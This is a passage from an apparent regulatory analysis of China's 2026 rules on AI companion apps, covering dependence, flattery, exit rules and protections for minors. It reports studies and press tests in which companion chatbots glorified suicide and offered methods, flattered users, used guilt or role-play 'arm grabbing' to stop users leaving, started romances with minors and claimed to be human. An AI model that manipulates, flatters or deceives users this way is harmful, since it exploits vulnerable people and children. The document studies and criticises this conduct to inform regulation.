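|---|---|---|
| Companion apps | 15.1 | 58–95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 65–100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 10–23% (both safer assistants) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10–23% (both safer assistants) |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came between these groups, with five or more harmful behaviours in 28% to 43% of its conversations.

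Several of the behaviours closely match Article 8(2), including glorifying suicide, moving the user towards action and inducing shame. The companion apps also played a "Best Friend" and a "Therapist", and even the lowest-scoring companion configuration averaged 12 harmful behaviours, so the cruel cheerleader was not solely responsible for the apps' results. When the user had a plan, the apps glorified suicide, encouraged action and supplied methods much more often than when the user had only passive thoughts, although Article 13 requires the strongest intervention when there is a plan.

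An AI judge made by OpenAI scored the conversations, and the six outside experts checked its definitions but not its scores. The judge might favour OpenAI's model, but it gave Anthropic's Claude an even better score. The larger limitation for China is the choice of companion apps. The simulated users were designed for Singapore, where Mandarin is an official language, but the apps were American, and the study did not include Xingye, Maoxiang or any other Chinese app.

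Research on Chinese-language conversations has so far focused on detection. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), for example, is a benchmark for assessing suicide risk in Chinese group chats. Assessing risk is relevant to the first paragraph of Article 13, but it is a different task from replying to the person, and a private conversation with an AI partner lacks other group members' reactions. No comparable public test of how Chinese companion apps respond to suicidal users seems to have appeared since July 2026.

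## Emotional dependence, excessive flattery and manipulation

Few users of companion apps reach the kind of crisis Article 13 covers. A more common worry is that a user slowly comes to prefer an AI character to other people, while the company earns more the longer the user talks to it. 段 and colleagues call this pull "anthropomorphic inducement" (拟人化诱导) and see it as the core risk the Measures address.

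Three provisions deal with it. In シティユーワ法律事務所's translation, their content is as follows:

- Article 8(5) bans pleasing users excessively, inducing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships.
- Article 8(6) bans using psychological manipulation or similar means to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests.
- Article 10 forbids providers to make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce addiction and dependence.

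The draft did not mention flattery. It banned "services that damage social relationships", which could have covered an app whose user neglected a friend. Its rule on unreasonable decisions listed algorithmic manipulation, misleading information and "emotional traps", and applied even without harm to the user's rights. The final text narrows both rules. In Article 10, however, it replaces "design goals" with "service goals", so a company cannot defend itself by saying it began aiming for addiction only after finishing the design.

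### What a regulator would have to prove

| Provision | Conduct | Harm to a user | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8(5) | Excessive pleasing | Dependence or addiction, and damage to real relationships | Not mentioned |
| Article 8(6) | Psychological manipulation or similar means | An unreasonable decision that harms the user's rights or interests | Not mentioned, though "manipulation" suggests it |
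| Article 10 | Adopting a forbidden goal | None needed | Required, since a goal is an intention |

A companion may comfort people, and Article 13 sometimes requires it to, so Article 8(5) must target something beyond warmth. Suppose a user complains that her sister forgot her birthday. The companion could sympathize by saying "That must have hurt", but if it says "She never deserved you, and you have me", it takes the user's side without knowing the facts and offers itself as a substitute for the sister. One such reply proves little, so the regulator would need to show that there was a pattern of them, that the user had become dependent, that a relationship had been damaged, and that the three were connected.

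"Induce" in Article 8(5) could mean either causing dependence or trying to cause it. The more sensible reading is that a provider breaches the article if it could have foreseen the dependence and did too little to prevent it. If the article required intent, it would rarely apply, because training can make a model more agreeable even if nobody at the company wanted to make anyone dependent. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users and echo their beliefs "sycophancy". *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) attributes it to training on consumers' preferences. If people rate agreeable replies more highly, the model learns to produce more of them.

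Causation is harder to prove, since a user may drop friends because of the app or turn to the app after losing friends. Zhang Ying similarly says that mental-health crises usually have several interacting causes, including a person's vulnerability and circumstances. Chat records would help, because they may show whether the user still had friends at the start and what the character said about them.

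Article 8(6) is easier to apply than Article 8(5) because it concerns a particular decision. If a character tells a user that it will be deleted tonight unless he buys a 500-yuan gift, and he pays with his rent money, the regulator can point to the message, the purchase and the loss. The article does not require him to be dependent on the character or to have lost friends. The wording of such a message usually makes its purpose obvious. If a character praises its user all day but does not steer them towards any decision, only Article 8(5) could apply.

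Under Article 10, a regulator would look at the company instead of the user, and the evidence would be planning documents, staff targets, the scores used to train the model and the results of product tests. A company may well write down "minutes per user per day" as a goal, as many consumer apps do, but it is unlikely to write down "addiction". Chen Liang, a law dean quoted in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), expects the rules to move companies away from maximising immersion and engagement. Article 10 does not ban engagement targets as such, but a regulator would have a much better case against a company that tested a jealous character against an easy-going one, saw that jealousy kept people talking, and released the jealous one for that reason.

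### A four-week trial of dependence

In a comparison of the draft with American laws, 辛, the Fudan University researcher, describes how dependence could develop. The character is always warm and never causes friction, so users trust it and confide in it. As they grow more absorbed, they reflect less on their own views and end up in a closed loop, without the corrections that real relationships provide. This account is plausible, but the best controlled evidence supports only parts of it.

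That evidence comes from a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, meaning distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Article 8(5) applies only if real relationships are also damaged, which is closer to the trial's separate measure of social contact.

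People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The link was strongest for dependence. But the researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot, so those who were already becoming isolated may have chatted more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, as did social contact. It is unclear whether the chatbot caused either change, because the study had no comparison group that didn't use one.

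In the randomised comparisons, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than people who typed for the same amount of time, though this advantage faded among heavy users. The comparison is imperfect because the engaging voice also led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), so adjusting for time hides any harm caused by the extra use. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything. Among heavy users, non-personal conversation was associated with more dependence. This casts some doubt on the Measures' exemption for question answering, which assumes that the danger lies in emotional talk.

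The text version was also the most supportive, with an average of about 23% of its messages reminding people of the value of human contact, more than in either voice version. Yet its users were more dependent than users of the voice versions. A provider therefore should not assume that having its characters recommend seeing friends is enough to deal with dependence.

The trial is also limited as evidence about companion apps because it tested ChatGPT, a general assistant, and 71.5% of the participants had never used a companion chatbot. Those who had were more dependent at the end. Participants used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The trial provides no information about the sessions of two hours or more that Article 18 singles out.

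### What users must be told

Article 18 requires three kinds of notice, and Article 19 then governs how users leave. All four safeguards changed after the draft.

| Safeguard | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | A prominent notice, plus a pop-up at first use and at each new login | "Effective measures", with no set moment |
| Responding to signs of overreliance or addiction | The provider assesses each user's dependence, intervenes if it finds addiction, and shows a pop-up that the content is AI-generated | If the provider finds such signs, a pop-up or other prominent notice that the content is AI-generated |
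| Interrupting long sessions | After two hours, a pop-up telling the user to pause | After every two hours, a message in the chat or a pop-up telling the user to watch the time |
| Letting users leave | Companionship services only | All covered services, with an explicit ban on continuing the interaction to stop users leaving |

The first notice applies to all users from the start and is in addition to the provider's duty to label AI-generated content. The second is required only when the provider sees signs of dependence. The final text dropped the express duty to assess dependence, but a provider that never looked for the signs would have a weak defence for not giving the second notice, because Article 10 requires providers to be able to warn of overreliance, guide users on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health.

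The third notice is the easiest to check because it depends only on elapsed time. After four hours of unbroken use, a user should have seen two reminders. But the Measures do not define "continuous". If a ten-minute break resets the timer, someone could spend eight hours a day in the app without seeing a reminder. The Measures also drop the draft's instruction to pause, so the provider does not have to suggest stopping.

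Allowing services to give the reminder in the chat may defeat its purpose. A character could say that it worries about the user's tired eyes and will be waiting tomorrow, which reminds the user of the time but also sounds like a partner's concern. A plain pop-up from the app would avoid this.

The notices may not help much. Liu Xiaochun, a legal scholar, told Xinhua that users who begin to confuse virtual ties with real ones should see a reminder such as "This is a machine, not a real person". Such a reminder should help people who are confused, who may include young children and some older users of voice services. But most adults who open a companion app know they are talking to a machine. The participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial knew they were using ChatGPT, and some still became more attached to it than others.

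People in the trial who held a different mistaken belief, that the chatbot shared their emotions, were more dependent at the end. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a notice should state that the character does not suffer when the user is away. Users do not learn this from an "AI-generated" label, particularly one beneath a message in which the character begs for company.

A notice could also do harm. Someone who confides in a character because nobody else will listen may find it humiliating to be reminded at that moment that it isn't a person. They might call a friend, or just feel more alone. Neither the trial nor the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues tested reminders, so they don't show which reaction is more common. Providers could find out cheaply by randomly varying the wording and timing of the pop-ups and asking users a month later how often they saw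 other people.

### Leaving the conversation

Article 19 requires providers to offer a convenient way to exit and to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, whether by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword.

This rule has the best experimental support. The evidence shows that companion apps do try to keep people from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether users say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was over half among some of the longest conversations. The company can therefore tell from a goodbye exactly when an engaged user is about to leave.

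The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played a human user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers read the replies and classed those that used emotional pressure as manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, or 37.4% across these five. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. Talkie is MiniMax's overseas sister app to Xingye, so its result gives Chinese inspectors a good reason to check Xingye, though it does not show how Xingye behaves.

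The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, demanding an answer, hinting at something interesting and, in role play, physically holding the user back.

To test whether these messages work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to say goodbye and received one of six replies at random. An "End Conversation" button appeared, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

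| Reply to the goodbye | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Claiming to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Saying that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role play | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Hinting at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

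The relative effects are large, but the most effective reply kept people only about 80 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did. The experiment does not show that such messages make anyone dependent, or that they still work after many conversations.

The hint kept people talking out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. The more forceful replies made people angry, and some wrote back to protest. In a review of 250 conversations that people had continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave. In 43% of the conversations, people answered politely and stayed out of good manners, even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

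The easy exit alone would not have prevented this, because the button was in plain view. Article 19's ban on prolonging the interaction matters more. 辛 expected even the draft, which did not name this tactic, to largely curb manipulative farewells.

A further experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. Manipulation can evidently succeed before a relationship forms, which is a reason to keep the exit rule separate from the rules on dependence. Chatting for an extra minute is hardly a decision that harms someone's lawful rights under Article 8(6), and it does not damage a friendship under Article 8(5), but Article 19 requires neither harm.

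Regulators cannot rely on complaints to find the worst offenders, because users will report a possessive character but not one that keeps them talking longer. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and judged the fictional company behind it. Replies in which the character grabbed the user's arm or claimed to need them made participants much more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it. The hint at one more thing had no such effect, although it had kept people longest and participants recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell.

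Some cases are unclear under Article 19. "I should go to bed soon" is probably not a request to leave, but "good night, I'm off" probably is, even without pressing a button. In role play, "I walk out of the door" may be part of the story, so the app may have to ask once whether the user wants to stop. If the app sends "I miss you" an hour after the user has left, the message does not prevent them from leaving. If it sends one every evening and the user begins to cancel dinners to answer, Article 8(5) is the better basis for action.

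### The missing threshold

AI law scholar Zhang Linghan told Southern Metropolis Daily that the greatest difficulty in applying the Measures is that it is unclear when a provider must intervene. There is no quantitative standard for when an AI has "induced addiction" or when a user's emotions call for intervention. A platform annoys or insults its users if it acts too early and may break the law if it acts too late.

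Time spent is a poor standard for identifying emotional dependence. Zhang Ying points out that a user deep in a discussion of philosophy and a user who has become dependent can look alike in behavioural data, since both may write long messages late at night and come back the next day.

One response is to write the missing standard. *短视频沉迷中的智能推荐算法反思与规制* (杨 and 潘, 2025) calls for clear criteria for identifying addiction to short videos. For companion apps, Zhang Ying describes assessment tools that break dependence down into thoughts, feelings, behaviour, trust and habits. SHIELD uses a language model to monitor conversations in real time for excessive attachment and crossed boundaries. Questionnaires like those in the MIT and OpenAI trial are a cheaper option. An app could ask users every few months whether they feel distressed without it and how often they see friends.

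Such a standard would make enforcement more consistent, but someone would still have to choose the cut-off. In the trial, dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week, but that average doesn't show whether the law should apply at 2, 3 or 4. Users who fear losing their companion would also learn to give answers that keep their scores low. Automatic monitoring avoids that problem but reduces privacy, and Zhang Ying doubts that small developers could afford it.

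董 and 汪 propose assessing risk in advance, in addition to their mental-state criterion. This could help a provider notice vulnerable people sooner, but it would not define when their use becomes harmful.

For most of these duties, a better answer is to regulate the design of the service instead of the state of the user. In the interview *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), 辛 argues that abstract principles need to become product requirements that companies can carry out and auditors can check. Article 19 already comes close to this. An inspector could repeat the farewell test on Maoxiang or Xingye with 200 simulated goodbyes and count the manipulative replies, without reading real users' chats or deciding whether anyone is dependent. De Freitas and colleagues found that two people classified such replies almost identically,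 and the result for Flourish suggests that a service can keep the rate at or near zero.

Flattery is harder to audit because some agreement is justified. An inspector could present AI characters with invented quarrels in which the user is plainly wrong, and count how often the characters take the user's side or advise cutting off contact with the other person. The inspector would still need to choose a pass mark, but it would apply to the product, which the company controls, and wouldn't require diagnosing the user.

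The first version of California's companion law also took the design approach. According to 辛, it would have required companies to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals, a technique used in gambling machines. Legislators dropped the clause after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of chatbot addiction to justify government intervention. The objection has some force against broad bans, since the four-week trial could not establish that chatbots cause dependence. It has much less force against a rule on farewells, because the experiments show a direct effect there and companies give up no legitimate benefit by letting users leave.

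Design duties cannot fully replace attention to individual users, because a person can become isolated around a character that never flatters or clings. Article 18 still requires the provider to make a judgement about such people, but the required response is only a notice, so the provider can set a low threshold and accept that it will often be wrong. Precision would matter far more if the provider had to limit the user's access or call the family.

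### Two users

Mei spends three hours every evening writing a fantasy story with an AI character. She has a job and sees her friends at weekends. Jun talks to an AI character for 30 minutes before bed. Over the past few months he has stopped answering his friends, and he now sees nobody outside work.

Mei gets the two-hour reminder every evening unless she takes a long break. A detector based on time would also flag her as overreliant, and she would see notices that her character, whose lines she half writes herself, is AI-generated. The reminder and notices do her little harm but have no obvious use. Her provider has probably not breached Article 8(5), however much the character praises her writing, because her relationships are intact. That would no longer be true if she began turning down her friends to keep writing.

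Jun never sees the two-hour reminder because he chats for only half an hour a day, though that would have made him the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial. The signs of trouble are in his messages, where he says, for example, that the character is the only one he talks to now. A provider that notices this must tell him that the replies come from an AI, which he already knows. Article 18 doesn't require the provider to ask about his friends or suggest that he call one, although Article 10's requirement of "guidance on emotional boundaries" could support such a question.

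Whether Jun's provider has breached Article 8(5) depends on what the character said to him and when he withdrew from his friends. If the character told him that his friends never understood him as it does, and he then withdrew from them, the regulator can point to flattery, dependence, damage and a likely connection between them. If he withdrew first, because of depression or a bereavement, and the character kept encouraging him to see people, the provider has a good defence. In that case the nightly conversation may be helping him, and ending it could leave him with no one to talk to.

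## Rules for minors and tests of how well they work

Article 14 of the Measures bans AI partners and AI relatives for anyone under 18, and a parent cannot waive the ban. Adults may have AI partners, under rules meant to limit any harm that follows.

### The rules by age

In シティユーワ法律事務所's translation, Articles 14 and 17 divide minors into two groups at the age of 14.

| | Under 14 | 14 to 17 | 18 and over |
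|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual relatives, partners and other "virtual intimate relationships" | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Other human-like interactive services | With a guardian's consent | Allowed | Allowed |
| Handling of personal information | With a guardian's consent | Under the general data rules | Under the general data rules |
| Minor mode | Required | Required | Not required |

The consent rule for data adds little, because the Personal Information Protection Law already requires a guardian's consent for children under 14. Article 17 also requires providers to audit how they handle minors' data, either themselves or through a specialist firm. The State Council's regulations on protecting minors online already require such an audit every year.

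Minor mode must include regular reminders of real life and time limits. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending, with settings that suit the child's age. Because Article 14 requires only an overview, it does not entitle guardians to read a teenager's chats. It also doesn't specify the time or spending limits, so each provider can choose its own.

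Providers must also take effective measures to identify minors while protecting users' privacy. Once a provider has identified a minor, it must switch the service to minor mode or take other measures under state rules. It must offer a channel for complaints, which matters most to adults misidentified as minors.

Article 8(4) bans content for minors that may lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour, cause them extreme emotions or encourage bad habits. A character that dares a boy to climb a construction crane breaks this rule even if he doesn't climb it, because the content only has to be capable of harm. The State Council's regulations describe such material in almost the same words but generally require only a warning before it appears. Read strictly, the ban could cover a frightening ghost story. Because the ban applies to content generated for minors, a provider might argue that it did not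 know the user was a child, but the duty to identify minors weakens that argument.

### From consent to a ban

The CAC's draft let a provider offer "emotional companionship" to any minor whose guardian explicitly agreed, so a 16-year-old could have had an AI boyfriend. The final text removes that option, but it lets a 16-year-old talk to an AI friend without anyone's permission.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
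|---|---|---|
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | No specific ban | Banned |
| Guardian's consent | For emotional companionship, at any age under 18 | For all other human-like services, under 14 only |
| Switch to minor mode | When the provider identifies a "suspected" minor | When the provider identifies a minor |
| Content harmful to minors | No separate rule | Article 8(4) |
| Deletion of a minor's past chats at a guardian's request | Yes | Not mentioned |

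Dropping the word "suspected" may matter because a provider can now say it suspected a user was a minor but had not yet identified the user as one.

Jiang Han, a researcher at the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, told the newspaper Beijing News that drawing the line at 14 protects young children while respecting older minors' right to develop in a digital world. The ban on intimate relationships, by contrast, applies equally to all minors, even though Chinese civil law regards a 17-year-old who lives mainly on their own wages as fully competent. But parental consent would be a weak safeguard for these services, because a parent who approves "an AI companion" may have no idea what it will say, and a teenager who wants a virtual partner has an obvious reason not to ask.

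### What the survey of minors can show

In the China Youth and Children Research Center's 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 60% had used AI. According to Xinhua, more than one in five preferred it to human company and "only wanted to chat with AI".

The second figure is alarming but hard to interpret, because Xinhua does not make clear whether it is a share of all the children or only of those who had used AI. That would be about 1,700 children in the first case and about 1,000, or 12% of the whole sample, in the second. As Xinhua reports it, the answer also has no time frame, so a child who felt this way for one evening after a quarrel could choose it as truthfully as one who has avoided classmates for months.

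The answer also does not show what the children did. Some may have wanted to avoid people but still gone to football practice, and others may have been withdrawn long before they tried a chatbot. The question was about AI in general, so it cannot show how many children had a virtual partner or used a companion app. The answer suggests that a sizeable minority find AI easier to talk to than people, which is a good reason to study them further. If the centre asked the same question again, the change would be more informative than the original figure, especially if it also asked which app the children used and whom else they had talked to that week.

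Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older adults may not use AI the most but become attached to it more easily, because it is always available, patient and compliant. This is plausible, but testing it would require data on other age groups as well as minors.

### Ten apps on the eve of the Measures

Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式* (2026) reported a test of ten companion apps on 14 July, the day before the Measures took effect. The apps included Maoxiang, Xingye, Zhumengdao and Yuni Neko. All ten had a minor mode, but only two had any way of checking age, and none fully blocked intimate role play with minors.

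The app Talkmaker asked new users whether they were 18 and required a name and identity card number from those who said yes. Zhumengdao asked only after the reporter claimed in a chat to be a 12-year-old pupil. Most of the others displayed a window suggesting minor mode, then let the reporter continue with a phone number. They did not ask for an age, a guardian or an emergency contact, although Article 12 would require such information starting the next day. One app did not require an account.

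In minor mode, the apps' responses depended on which relationship the reporter asked for. Three apps, including Yuni Neko, refused to let a character play the user's mother or father. Maoxiang allowed it, and the character then told the supposed child to share private thoughts only with him. Five apps immediately agreed to play an older brother or sister, including two that had refused to play a parent, Yuni Neko and Youguang.

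Characters that at first refused a romance with the reporter often accepted it later in the same story, including some that had refused because the user was too young. The apps seem to have screened individual messages without keeping track of what the user had already said about their age. PinkTalk's minor mode still had 11 characters, some of them adults, with whom a user could begin a romance.

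Other failures could put a child in more immediate danger. When the reporter asked whether a character was a real person and suggested meeting, several characters kept pretending to be human. Some named a place to meet, so a child who believed them might go there. When the reporter expressed extreme distress, only Zhumengdao displayed a helpline. But when the reporter said they wanted to talk only to the AI from now on, most apps encouraged contact with parents and friends.

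The test is a baseline because most of these duties were not yet in force, though the companies had known about them for three months. The newspaper does not report how often it repeated each request, and a language model can give different answers to the same message. The results therefore show that these failures can happen, but not how often. The reporter was also looking for weaknesses, which many children would not do, though some are very persistent.

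### The first months under the Measures

北京日报 (Beijing Daily) tried several apps immediately after the Measures took effect and published its findings on 16 July in *“AI陪伴”新规落地*. The table combines those findings with details on MoMood from Southern Metropolis Daily.

| App | Check on new users | What minors could use |
|---|---|---|
| EVE | Name and identity card number | Nothing, as the app is for adults only |
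| MoMood | Age question, then name and identity card number for adults | English practice or emotional counselling, after giving a guardian's details |
| Xingye | No immediate real-name check | A small number of characters, such as a study challenge; no access from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.; guardian's details required |
| Zhumengdao | No immediate real-name check | 40 minutes a day, at most 50 yuan per payment and 200 yuan a month; different characters for three age bands; guardian's details required |
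| Maoxiang | No immediate real-name check | Tutors and similar characters on the home page, none of which the reporter could open |

Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that several apps began requiring identity checks as users arrived from Doubao and Qwen. But three of the best-known companion apps still let new users start without an identity check.

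Zhumengdao's limits on time and spending are strict, but they do not control what a character says. One of the few characters it kept available to children aged 9 to 15 was a "praise simulator". In minor mode during the ten-app test, a character of that name had hesitated and then agreed to be the reporter's partner. Zhumengdao may have corrected the character in the days between the two reports, but the case shows that a harmless description is not enough to make a character suitable for children.

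On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online. According to Southern Metropolis Daily, the campaign's second phase was to examine how platforms verify users who enter or leave minor mode, and whether the mode still contained features that encourage addiction.

A month after the Measures took effect, Beijing News's *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026) found similar gaps. Its reporters tested eight unnamed companion apps. Two required a real name and identity card number, but neither compared the user's face with the card. The other six showed a pop-up about minor mode that users could dismiss. Some apps did not let users enter an age below 18, so they recorded every child as an adult.

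The reporters also found a character in one app's minor mode that accepted a romantic role after some reluctance. Over only 11 messages, the app recommended paid extras three times, including one that cost 3.50 yuan. Article 14 does not ban such offers but lets guardians limit spending, which they cannot do if they don't know the account exists.

Beijing News interviewed one such child, a schoolgirl it calls Zhou Qi (周琦), in her last year of junior high school. She had used the same app for two years and nine months, so she was probably about 12 when she began. She had one minor account and three adult accounts. The adult accounts offered mostly romance and had no time limit, while the minor account offered friendship. When the app began to require real names, she used family members' identity details. She chatted for two or three hours on school days and at least five in the holidays. She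 had spent nearly 300 yuan and said she had become emotionally dependent. Her parents did not know.

The girl's case shows how the safeguards can fail together. The real-name check accepted another person's valid details, so the app recorded her as an adult. Minor mode, with its time limit and reports to guardians, then no longer applied to her main accounts. One case cannot show how many children do this, and newspapers look for striking cases.

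Fujian Daily's *莫让未成年人迷失于AI情感陪伴* (2026) described a similar weakness on 14 September, after a reporter downloaded a few apps at random. One app asked about age only when the conversation contained an obvious clue, such as a mention of homework. Another again showed a window that users could simply close.

According to all the reports, many children could still reach services for adults. These tests do not show a trend, because each newspaper chose its own apps and methods. The difference between two out of ten apps in July and two out of eight in August could be due to the choice of apps alone.

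### The dilemma of age checks

Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that providers would find it extremely difficult to implement provisions such as minor mode. The tests suggest that building the mode is fairly easy but identifying the children who should be in it is hard.

A provider can ask users their age. This costs almost nothing and collects little data, but it only works if children answer honestly. They have a strong reason to lie when the version for minors contains only a few tutors or, as on Maoxiang in July, nothing they could open.

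Real-name checks catch more minors because a child needs an adult's details to pass. Zhang Shule, an industry commentator, told Beijing Daily that the checks make evasion slower and harder but that a few children will still get around them. The checks confirm that the name and number belong to a real adult, but they can't show whether that adult is holding the phone. Comparing the user's face with the ID card would solve much of this problem, but it would require biometric data from people who mostly want a private conversation. Chinese rules in force since June 2025 also forbid companies from making face recognition the only way to verify identity when another method would serve the same purpose.

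The privacy risk falls mainly on adults. A leaked database that connects legal names with sexual fantasies or thoughts of suicide could ruin lives. China's national online identity service, which opened in 2025, could reduce the risk by confirming a person's age without giving the app their name or ID number. But the state would then hold more of the information about who had signed up, and some users would consider that worse.

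Providers can instead infer age from conversations, but the clues can mislead. Beijing Daily reports that Maoxiang warned one user about a "risk" of being a minor after they wrote about growing taller and being 170 cm tall, a height many adults share. Parents may also mention homework, while a careful teenager may avoid the subject.

Suppose an app has 1 million users, 10% of whom are minors. Its software recognises 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. At these invented rates, it would miss 20,000 minors and wrongly flag 45,000 adults.

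| Users | Number | Flagged as minors | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Adults | 900,000 | 45,000 | 855,000 |

More than a third of the flagged users would be adults. If the app moved all flagged users to minor mode, 45,000 adults would lose their usual characters and have to complain, probably by sending in an identity document. The app would also treat 20,000 children as adults.

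Even so, asking only flagged users for proof of age may be the better starting point, because the app would collect documents from 45,000 adults instead of 900,000. The software would have to examine everyone's messages, but Article 13 already requires providers to look for signs of a crisis, so the added intrusion is smaller than it first appears. Zhang Shule similarly suggests that providers look for accounts that are active mainly after school and in the holidays, ask those users to confirm their age, and occasionally require a face check from those whose age is in doubt.

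The app could also require proof of age from anyone who opens a romantic character, whether or not the software has flagged them. Users who only want to practise English would then not have to submit documents. This would help less on apps where nearly every character is romantic, but it would focus the checks on the relationships that Article 14 bans.

Neither approach works if the user can ignore the result. On Maoxiang, users could close the warning and keep chatting. A Beijing Daily reporter who claimed to be 13 received the same warning as the user who mentioned their height. A remark about height only raises suspicion, so it is reasonable to let that user continue until there is better evidence, but when a user says they are 13, the app should at least stop the conversation until it has checked their age.

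Minors can also be hurt when a service identifies them correctly. One young user told Beijing Daily that after declaring themselves under 18, they could no longer talk to characters they had known for a long time, and the characters disappeared from their page. In Beijing News's *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026), a self-described minor complained that an app had restricted a companion they had paid for without giving notice, and that they couldn't find customer service. A provider cannot lawfully keep a child's virtual partner running, but it could explain the change, refund unspent money and direct the child to someone to talk to. Article 14 only requires providers to have a complaint channel.

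### Brothers, teachers and talking toys

The Measures define neither "virtual relative" nor "virtual intimate relationship", though China's Civil Code partly clarifies the first. It counts spouses, blood relations and relations by marriage as relatives, and brothers and sisters as close relatives. The apps that refused to play a parent but agreed to play a brother therefore made a distinction that has no basis in the law.

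Chinese children may use "older brother" (哥哥) for a sibling, a cousin or any slightly older boy, and a woman may use it for her boyfriend. Beijing Daily found many characters called "older brother", "guardian" or "family member" under romance tags, some with hundreds of thousands of conversations. Such a character is off limits to minors whether a regulator sees him as a relative or a partner. But a character who is a young swimming coach, and whom children call "older brother" out of politeness, is neither a relative nor a partner. The app has to classify characters by their role in the conversation, because a keyword filter would block the coach and miss a virtual boyfriend with an ordinary name.

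The ban can apply to an AI teacher, because the Chinese wording adds "and the like" after relatives and partners, which extends it to other intimate relationships. It cannot cover every emotional bond, because Article 14 allows minors to use other human-like interactive services, which by definition all involve sustained emotional interaction. If closeness alone made a relationship "intimate", the ban would cover all of these services and leave none for a guardian to consent to. An AI friend should therefore be lawful, and so should an AI teacher who encourages a nervous pupil all year, but it is not lawful for an AI teacher to tell a 15-year-old that they share a special love.

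On this reading, Article 14 does not ban a virtual "best friend", though one that tells a child to trust nobody else may do as much harm as a virtual father that says the same. To act against it, a regulator would have to rely on Article 8(4) or on the rules about dependence.

Toys raise the question at a much younger age. Xinhua's *从玩具到伙伴* (2026) describes a toy that speaks as Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and responds to a child's feelings. It also describes Fuzozo, a toy that recognises emotions and has a long-term memory. Such toys probably count as human-like interactive services, so a child under 14 would need a guardian's consent to use them. The Ultraman toy does not play a relative, but small children often give their dolls family roles, and Article 14, read literally, would forbid a talking doll to play the baby in a game of house. A sensible regulator would allow a ten-minute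 game but object to a doll that presents itself as the child's sister every day.

A toy with a mother's cloned voice is a harder case. Parents who work in a distant city might want one for a child who lives with grandparents. A toy that only plays the mother's recordings does not simulate her, but one that generates new sentences as "Mum" is clearly a virtual relative, and her consent would not make it lawful. The ban may seem harsh on this family, but it also prevents companies from selling a simulated parent to a recently bereaved child.

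Consumer bodies in Yunnan, Guizhou and Guangxi later tested 15 AI toys against the Measures and the laws on minors and personal information. 中国消费者报's *AI玩具比较试验* (2026) reported the results in October. The toys cost 228 to 1,499 yuan, and all met the national standards for physical, battery and chemical safety. Only four had the full set of core guardian functions, such as parental controls and time limits. Seven, including Fuzozo, were weak at recognising and blocking risky questions.

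Updates had added some guardian functions to five of the toys since the Measures took effect. This is modest evidence that the rules changed products, although the makers may have planned the updates anyway. The consumer bodies bought the toys online as ordinary customers, so they tested what a family would have received. Parents could not have relied on the toy safety standards, because toys that passed every physical test still failed to block dangerous conversations.

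## Companionship for older people

The Measures bar virtual relatives for minors but not for older people. Article 6 encourages providers to expand "in an orderly manner" (as translated in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026) into culture, childcare, companionship for older people and support for particular groups, such as people with special needs.

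The CAC's draft named only culture and companionship for older people as encouraged uses, and it encouraged providers to expand only after they had fully demonstrated that their services were safe and reliable. The final text lists more uses and drops that condition. In *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, Concordia AI (2026) counts the longer list among several signs that the final text is friendlier to industry.

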